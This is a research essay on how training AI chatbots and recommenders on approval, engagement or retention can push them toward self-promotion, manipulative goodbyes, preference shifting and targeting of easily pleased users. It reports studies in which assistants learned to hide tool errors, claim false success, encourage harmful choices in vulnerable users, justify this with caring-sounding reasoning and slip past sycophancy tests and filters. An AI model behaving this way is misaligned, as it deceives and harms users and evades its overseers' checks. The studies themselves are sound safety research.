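A reward for approval can cause a model to promote itself only if promotion raises its approval score, or at least doesn't lower it. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same ad in four places in a chatbot's answer and had people compare the versions in pairs, collecting over 18,000 judgements. People tended to prefer versions in which the ad was harder to notice. When the researchers labelled the ad as sponsored, the preferred place moved towards the end of the answer. Every version contained an ad, so the study doesn't measure how much approval a chatbot would gain by leaving it out. But it suggests that if a model did promote something, a reward for approval would push it to do so discreetly.

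A chatbot can promote products very effectively without most users noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time with a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 26.8 per cent with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 per cent with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22 per cent of the people this last chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

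People who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used search. Much of the gap may be due to the pleasure of talking about books, but the steering evidently didn't eliminate the gap. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Some people minded, but only after learning about the sponsorship, so a rating at the end of an ordinary chat would come too early to reflect their objection.

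It also matters which measure of approval the AI is trained on. Suppose 22 per cent of the shop's customers notice that the assistant is disparaging the telephone line and rate it half a point lower, while the others rate it as before. The average rating falls by 0.11. Suppose also that 40 per cent of customers would normally use the assistant again within a month, and that the remark raises this to 45 per cent among those who don't notice the bias and lowers it to 30 per cent among those who do. The overall share rises to 41.7 per cent. With these invented numbers, training on ratings would discourage the remark and training on retention would encourage it.

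The same reasoning applies to friends and professionals. An assistant that tells a worried user to see a doctor may get a good rating for sensible advice, but she may go to the doctor instead of the assistant next time. Neither these experiments nor Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of a flattering AI measured whether chatbots talk people out of seeking such help.

### The missing experiment

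Nobody appears to have trained a model on users' approval and then measured whether it promotes itself. Parikh's study comes closest. He examined three families of open models with a published version from each stage of training. He had each version choose among brands that included the market leader, such as Nike for running shoes, and the brand models most often recommend, such as Brooks. Training to follow requests hardly changed the choice, but subsequent training on preferences raised the recommended brand's share over the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points.

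The preference data contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one model family, Parikh found only three in which the preferred answer to a request for advice named the advice brand. The models must have learned a broader idea of what makes a good answer and applied it to brands. A model could in principle learn to praise itself in the same indirect way. But other models, not users, had mostly judged which answers were better, and Parikh didn't test whether this stage of training made a model favour its own maker.

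As a simple first test, Meta could take the three versions of its chatbot that it trained with different weights on hearts and ask each to compare Meta's chatbot with its rivals. If the versions trained on hearts favoured Meta's chatbot more, the reward for approval would be a likely cause. However, hearts reward a pleasing message, so Meta would learn little about the effects of rewarding return visits.

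A fuller experiment would start from one open model and train separate copies on task success alone, on task success plus ratings, and on task success plus return visits. Each copy would serve real users under an invented name, with an invented maker, so that nothing in its training text could favour either. The names would have to rotate among the copies in case users preferred one name. Users would also need real alternatives, such as a rival chatbot and a human helpline, so that the experiment could test whether a model learns to keep people away from them.

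The test questions should have known right answers, with the assistant being the best source of help in some and the rival or the helpline in others. The researchers would measure how often the assistant recommended itself when it shouldn't. They would need roughly 1,400 test conversations per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in this rate from 30 to 35 per cent. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since two copies trained in the same way can turn out differently.

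If the copy trained on return visits wrongly recommended itself more often than the copy trained on task success, approval would be the cause. Finally, they could swap the names, as Lehr and colleagues did, to find out what the copy had learned to promote. If it recommended whichever name it was given, it would have learned to promote whatever it identifies as itself. It would have learned to promote a particular brand if it kept recommending its old name.

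## Keeping the user coming back

A company can also reward an AI for how much people use it. Suppose a man opens a video app at eleven at night to see the goals from a football match and is still watching clips at one in the morning. His engagement that night was high, but if asked about the evening, he may say he wishes he had gone to bed, which would count as low satisfaction. Retention depends on whether he still uses the app next month.

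Companies that recommend videos and posts have been choosing between these measures for much longer than chatbot companies have, and some of their experiments ran for years.

### From clicks to surveys

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube describes two changes to what it measures when recommending videos. At first it relied on clicks, which favoured videos with misleading titles. A viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos and find only fans discussing the match in their bedrooms. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It now measures "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change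 to "focus on satisfaction" came in 2016.

Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how the rest would answer. Such predictions can be inaccurate. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and research institutions, where one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A satisfied viewer may also be misinformed. YouTube gives the example of people who are very happy with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and it uses separate accuracy assessments to keep such videos out of its recommendations.

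Two experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues show why the length of a test matters. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some measures of quality from its ranking for a random group of users, which mostly let through more clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would probably have led to the wrong choice in both cases.

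Ranking by engagement does bring people back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Several platforms at the workshop had run similar tests for longer and found that retention fell too. The ordinary rankings in these tests also took quality into account, so the declines can't be attributed to engagement alone.

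Facebook has accepted some loss of engagement. After it changed its video recommendations in late 2017, total time on the site fell by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day (WGBH, 2018). That is roughly two out of about 43 minutes per daily user. Whatever the cause, the number of daily users rose slightly over the same period, so time and visits can move in opposite directions.

In January 2018 Facebook began a larger change, giving friends' posts priority in the News Feed, as reported in Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). It compared users who had the new ranking with a group who kept the old one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Satisfaction with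 a whole product seems much harder to change than the time people spend on it.

### Consuming more than one wants

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that even a well-meaning company can confuse engagement with satisfaction. They compare such a company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guests were hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

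In their model, the user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. With probability p, an item catches the impulsive side, which moves on to the next item before the reflective side can decide to leave. A session therefore consists of some items that the user wanted, followed by some that the user consumed on impulse:

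expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Chance of wanting more (q) | Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
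| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A company that sees only session length can't tell a 19-item session that was worth almost nothing to the user from a 20-item session that was worth a great deal. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest session it can produce this way gives the user exactly zero net value.

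Content that is harder to put down can also be better. Suppose v rises from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user then gains most from sessions of about 12 items, and up to that point longer sessions mean happier users. But a company that maximises engagement would extend sessions to almost 30 items, where the net value is again zero.

In this model, return visits are more informative than session length, because the reflective side decides whether to open the app and knows what to expect. A visit therefore shows that the user expects some gain, however small, unless opening the app is itself an impulse. The model also leaves out the way addiction can make past use change how much a person wants or enjoys the next dose.

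### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preferences diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in a single random order.

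The table shows the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
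| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

Users therefore only slightly preferred the tweets selected by the ranking, and they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the site. In one long-running comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, users with a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. A ranking can evidently have a large effect on how much people use a site and very little effect on whether they say they want what they see.

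Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan content, but mainly because it left out tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So asking users what they want would reduce some problems with engagement ranking but could make their feeds more one-sided.

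The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement ranking, so a real platform might find more civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Chatbots selected for longer conversations

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among things that other people have made, a chatbot can write whatever keeps a particular person talking. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, was unusually open about trying to do this. Its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) treats longer conversations and return visits as signs that a chatbot is entertaining.

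The company's chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button for another, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

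| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. The second improved retention about twice as much while hardly lengthening conversations. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the exact ratio is unclear, but a company choosing among these versions by conversation length would have picked the one that kept the fewest users.

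A user who presses the button for another reply is deliberately complaining about the last one, which may explain why avoiding those presses helped. People at the workshop on content ranking had a similar impression from social media, where deliberate actions such as saving a post or writing a long comment tended to be more valuable for retention than passive ones.

Irvine and colleagues didn't retrain the chatbot on these rewards, so their experiment shows the effect of selecting replies, not what a model would learn to write. They also didn't examine whether the users who stayed were better off. The results do show that the choice of approval signal matters a lot. Chai's users gave the maximum four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no measurable effect on conversation length. Rewarding Meta's chatbot for hearts even led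 it to end conversations early.

### When the user says goodbye

To train a reward model on whether conversations continue, Chai labelled the last reply or last few replies in each conversation as failures. The last reply often answers a goodbye, so a polite farewell would usually count as a failure. A reply that keeps the user talking would count as a success.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They first found that people said goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of real conversations with three chatbots, and more often in longer ones. They then had GPT‑4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps, and say goodbye after four exchanges.

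Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4 per cent of cases overall. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss and describing the character physically stopping the user from leaving. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never responded manipulatively.

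De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent one of three prepared goodbyes, received a randomly assigned reply, and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Said it had one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
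| Grabbed the user's arm and refused to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complained that it hadn't had an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Asked whether the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Said that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The teaser was by far the most effective, and curiosity helped explain why. With the other replies, people often sent extra messages out of annoyance or politeness. Enjoyment didn't account for the effect of any of the replies. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. The researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to stay. People who really need to leave might be harder to delay.

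In a further experiment, these tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, but the results suggest that rewarding longer conversations could favour replies that rewarding retention would discourage.

It's unclear whether any reward taught the apps to behave like this. Chai is known to have selected replies to keep the conversation going, at least in 2023, but it had the lowest rate of the five. A character who seizes the user's arm also sounds like romantic fiction, which the models could have imitated. Companies or the people who create the characters could also have asked for clinginess in their instructions. The difference between Flourish and the other apps fits the commercial explanation, but the apps differ in many other ways.

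General-purpose chatbots have subtler ways to continue a conversation, such as ending an answer with a question. *DarkBench*, the test used earlier to measure brand bias, has a category called "user retention", which covers attempts to befriend the user. Kran and colleagues found such attempts in 77 per cent of answers, but the prompts were designed to provoke them, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone came back.

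A closing question can also be either useful or just a way to keep the user talking. An offer to turn advice about a difficult landlord into a letter may save the user some work. An offer to reveal the one mistake that most tenants make is a teaser, because the chatbot could have included the mistake in its answer. Counting closing questions wouldn't distinguish between these offers. It also wouldn't show which reward led to the questions. Cursor's programming model, for example, learned to ask more questions because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

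### Loneliness and dependence

If lonely people talk to chatbots more, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if chatbots don't make them lonelier. Randomised trials can test whether chatbots cause loneliness by assigning people a chatbot, or a particular kind of chatbot, at random.

The results are mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes two later trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health. These findings are compatible if a conversation relieves loneliness temporarily without changing what causes it.

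Luettgau and colleagues also found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but their well-being didn't improve. People could keep returning to such an adviser because it seems helpful, so a company can't assume from repeat visits that the AI is improving their lives.

These null results are failures to find a benefit, which isn't the same as finding harm. The clearest sign of harm in the trials covered so far is a small drop in satisfaction with social life among people who used Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering AI for three weeks. Small effects are also easy to miss. Large changes to how social media feeds are ranked have typically moved measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Even a small average effect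 could matter if a billion people use the product, or if most of the effect came from a few people who were badly affected.

Randomly assigning people to a chatbot also doesn't show what heavy use does, because participants still decide how much to talk. If those who talk most end up loneliest, growing loneliness could be the reason they talked so much. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

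### Conversations that users may come to regret

Trials are small compared with the number of conversations that companies have on record. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. They call this "situational disempowerment".

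A transcript seldom reveals a person's values or what happened afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such distortion. A smaller Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation about a partner would count as severe for values if the user systematically left the moral judgement to Claude, and severe for actions if the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale that still allows many disagreements about whether a case was mild or moderate.

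Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

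The averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually validated what they already thought and seldom invented facts. In some of the worst conversations, it confirmed that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against the user. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. Users generally asked for these things and rarely objected. Some later told Claude that a message it had drafted "wasn't me".

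Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. Where there were signs that distortion had happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those whose judgements or actions had been at odds with their values gave far fewer.

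The ratings in that last group are low partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expression of regret, and someone who regrets taking advice is unlikely to rate it highly. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more worrying, since most of them showed no sign of knowing that anything was wrong.

None of this shows that users would have rated a better answer lower. The ratings compared come from different conversations, so people who asked Claude to judge their partner may rate more generously than people whose code didn't work. A user who liked a ready-made message might have liked help writing her own just as much. Each rating also applies to the whole conversation rather than the particular reply that created the risk.

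The study's evidence about trends is also hard to interpret because users choose whether to leave ratings. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the year, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Better models may have given users fewer basic errors to complain about, in which case personal conversations would make up more of the rated sample even if nothing else had changed.

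They then tested whether a preference model would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit them, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. Selecting from more answers did not clearly raise or lower the share that could disempower the user. If users do rate these answers more highly, this preference model did not simply reproduce that preference, but it did not clearly counteract it either.

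That result is weaker than it sounds. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers sometimes classified seemingly equivalent answers differently, which could hide a slight preference. Reinforcement learning also optimizes much more strongly than picking the best of 32 answers. The test still suggests that a developer who trains on broader criteria than users' approval can avoid at least a strong incentive to take over people's decisions.

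### What companies say they optimise

According to YouTube's help page, its recommender aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Such a statement can be true but tell readers little about what the system rewards. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue an objective. Managers have goals for the whole company, such as the number of daily users. Teams have goals for the next six to twelve months, which they check against users who haven't received the new features. Each launch must pass a test lasting a week or two. Finally, the ranking formula gives weights to predictions such as the chance of a click.

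A company could sincerely aim for satisfaction at the first level but reward clicks at the fourth, perhaps because it believes clicks lead to satisfaction or because it can't measure satisfaction quickly enough. The platforms at the workshop had no agreed method even for finding the weights that would maximise retention. Experiments have to be large and run for a long time, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

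The same levels apply to chatbots. When OpenAI chose the version of GPT‑4o that users were more likely to come back to daily, return visits influenced the launch, whether or not they were also a reward in training. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that retention targets and usage-based prices encourage AI companies to prolong interaction even where people would be better off with less. Usage-based prices do give a company a reason to want more use, but the effect of a flat subscription is less clear. Each extra message costs the company money, while a cancelled subscription loses it revenue, so the company should care more about whether customers stay than about how long they talk. *Position* infers the effect on models from these incentives and doesn't examine any company's actual rewards.

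### Habit or usefulness

People may return to a chatbot because it helped them last time, because opening it has become a habit, or because a notification reminded them of it. They may also return because it failed to help, as when Alibaba customers had to contact support again about the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that usefulness keeps users coming back. Chai kept more users by choosing replies that they were less likely to reject, and both YouTube and Facebook found that better content helped keep users in the long run. Other evidence shows that people can keep using a product without benefiting much from it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. If those people had been returning mainly because the sites improved their lives, quitting should have made them less happy.

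Researchers could run the same kind of experiment with a chatbot by paying a random group of regular users to stop using it for a month. If the chatbot was useful, their work should take longer or turn out worse without it, and they should go back to it when they next have a suitable task. If they used it mainly out of habit, they should lose little, and many should use it less afterwards. A simpler test would be to vary notifications at random. If reminders lead to more visits but no more completed tasks, they have raised retention without making the chatbot more useful.

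The same person can return to a chatbot both because it is useful and out of habit. A programmer may consult one dozens of times a day because it saves her hours, but also open it habitually for questions she could answer faster herself. A reward for return visits counts both kinds of use equally. It does not reward a chatbot for helping someone complete a tax return so well that he has no reason to open it again until the following year.

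## Changing users and singling out those who are easily pleased

A man who wants only football highlights is hard for a video app to keep happy, because there are only so many matches in a week. If he develops a taste for transfer gossip, the app can please him at any hour. An app that encourages this taste will score better with him later without getting better at finding highlights. An AI can also gain approval without changing people's tastes, by giving frank advice to users who reward frankness and empty reassurance to users who reward that.

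### Making users easier to please

Suppose a company judges its news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that the recommender can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The user base can change because individuals develop new interests or because unpredictable users leave.

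Whether a system learns to do this depends on the training method as well as the score. Krueger and colleagues show this with a simple game in which investing lowers a learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The learner is meant to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never invest. Ordinary training mostly produced learners that didn't invest. The researchers then trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Investing often spread without any learner having to plan ahead, because learners that had invested earlier had higher scores when they were compared.

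Companies select models in a similar way when they release whichever version did best in an A/B test. Even if training scores each answer separately, a version could do better in a month-long test because its early answers made users easier to please later.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Copying the best recommenders improved accuracy sooner, but changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, the experiment shows only that a training method can amplify them. They also tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This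 largely worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

A recommender can also learn to pursue later rewards directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. Users with particular preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise engagement over a whole sequence of items.

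They then valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. Random picks are a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| What the recommender maximised | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
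|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three values, long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that saw only engagement would choose the second recommender, although its users ended up with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The third recommender produced 30 per cent less engagement than the second. It did well in the other columns partly because it was trained on those measures.

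Real companies can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Recommenders trained using this model ranked in the same order, but it overestimated the sum of the three values for the one that maximised engagement, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers say that they chose a set-up in which a recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will be like that.

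### Which version of the user should count

Valuing everything by people's initial preferences would make any change of mind look like a loss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgement an AI should serve when the user changes and the AI can influence the change. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, and each later showing is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, then H showings are worth

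−100 + 100·(H − 1) = 100·(H − 2)

An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it expects more than two showings. An AI that maximises his final judgement will convert him even if there is only one showing, because he will make that judgement after he has been converted.

Serving Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but if he had started as a believer, the AI would work to keep him one. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. Derek, another character in the paper, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

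Training on only the user's next reaction doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It rules out influence that takes a long time to work, but encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as satisfied as without the AI, and in Bob's case the only option that meets this condition is to do nothing.

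The same numbers can also result from influence that most people would welcome. If the AI offered piano lessons that Bob dreaded until he had taken one, converting him would look like good teaching. His ratings would be identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them which kind of influence has occurred.

An AI's ability to change its users complicates the case for asking them later. A customer who rates a chat after a week knows whether her $40 refund arrived, and the AI can't make it arrive by influencing her. But when someone rates advice about how to live, a delay also gives the AI more time to change the user. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this problem has a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

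### Evidence from real feeds

Bob and the recommenders' users are invented, but researchers have also tested whether a real feed changes real people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave active American users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the experiment had 4,965 participants, and the effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. That could explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect when they switched the algorithm off. If the algorithm had already changed people's views, removing it might not change them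 back.

Other experiments have found little influence. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes, but exposure was short, so the study can't rule out effects that take weeks to build up.

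The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change its users, but it doesn't show that changing them helped the algorithm meet its objective. Opinions may have shifted as a side effect of showing people posts they were likely to click. To test whether the algorithm has an incentive to change users, researchers would have to compare a ranking trained on long-term engagement with one trained on the next click, then check whether the first shifted people towards interests that are easier to serve.

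*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. The platform caused the first change, but the recommender still used the new behaviour as evidence of what people wanted. It would presumably do the same if its own suggestions had caused the change.

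### Learning whom to please

In the effort model, an assistant can score higher by treating customers differently. Suppose that 98 of every 100 customers give half a point for a unit of charm and the other two give 2 points. With the same values as before (a = 1 and g = 0.5), an assistant that can't tell customers apart gets an average of 0.53 points per unit of charm, so it puts 0.98 units of effort into the task and 0.04 into charm. An assistant that can tell them apart gives the 98 customers a full unit of task effort and no charm, and gives the other two no task effort and 2 units of charm. It scores slightly higher, and its average efforts are still 0.98 and 0.04. A test that measured only averages couldn't distinguish the two assistants, even though the second does nothing useful for two of every 100 customers.

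Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in language models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate roughly 128,000 opening situations. Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small model, played the assistant, and in most settings a copy of it also played the user and rated the replies. The researchers labeled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, trained the assistant on them, and had the new version talk to more simulated users. They repeated this cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

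| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To hide the error |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having enjoyed the harmful option after choosing it | To leave out the drawbacks so that more users chose it |
| Political questions | Agreement with their position | To agree strongly, however extreme the position |

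In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and the user didn't see the error. The assistant learned to claim success, to question whether the user should travel at all (for instance, because of the weather in New York), and to ask for more details as if it had never tried to book. The last two tactics don't require a false statement, so checking whether the assistant's claims are true could miss them.

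At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement and had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other group was independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising almost everyone else appropriately. This also happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the assistant could learn to use other differences between the groups.

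This is stronger evidence about approval than simply comparing a model before and after training. One training run produced good advice for one group and bad advice for the other, so general damage to the model can't explain the difference. The assistant had behaved well in this setting before training, and the groups differed only in their descriptions and in what they rewarded.

### Reasons that sounded caring

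Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy assistant write private reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done during training. In that reasoning, the assistant almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Sometimes it misread the situation to reach that conclusion, and quite often it was willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit.

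The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. Training rewarded only the replies, but it also changed the reasons the assistant gave for them. These passages suggest that a developer who searched the reasoning for plans to exploit users might find mostly concern for their welfare. They don't prove that the assistant intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

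### Safeguards and tests that missed the problem

Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Filtering worked better in some settings. Before training, a second model, GPT‑4o Mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

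Standard tests often failed to reveal the change. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting rewarded bad advice, the scores didn't differ at all. This makes sense because the test questions didn't contain the signs the assistant had learned to look for. Adding safety data improved the models' test scores but did little to change how they treated the susceptible users.

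A language model judge could recognise blatant cases when reading conversations like those in training, but it was worse at spotting subtle steering. Usually only the developer has such conversations. An outsider could instead send a model pairs of messages that differ in one detail about the user and compare the replies, but this works only if the outsider guesses which detail matters.

### How realistic the experiment was

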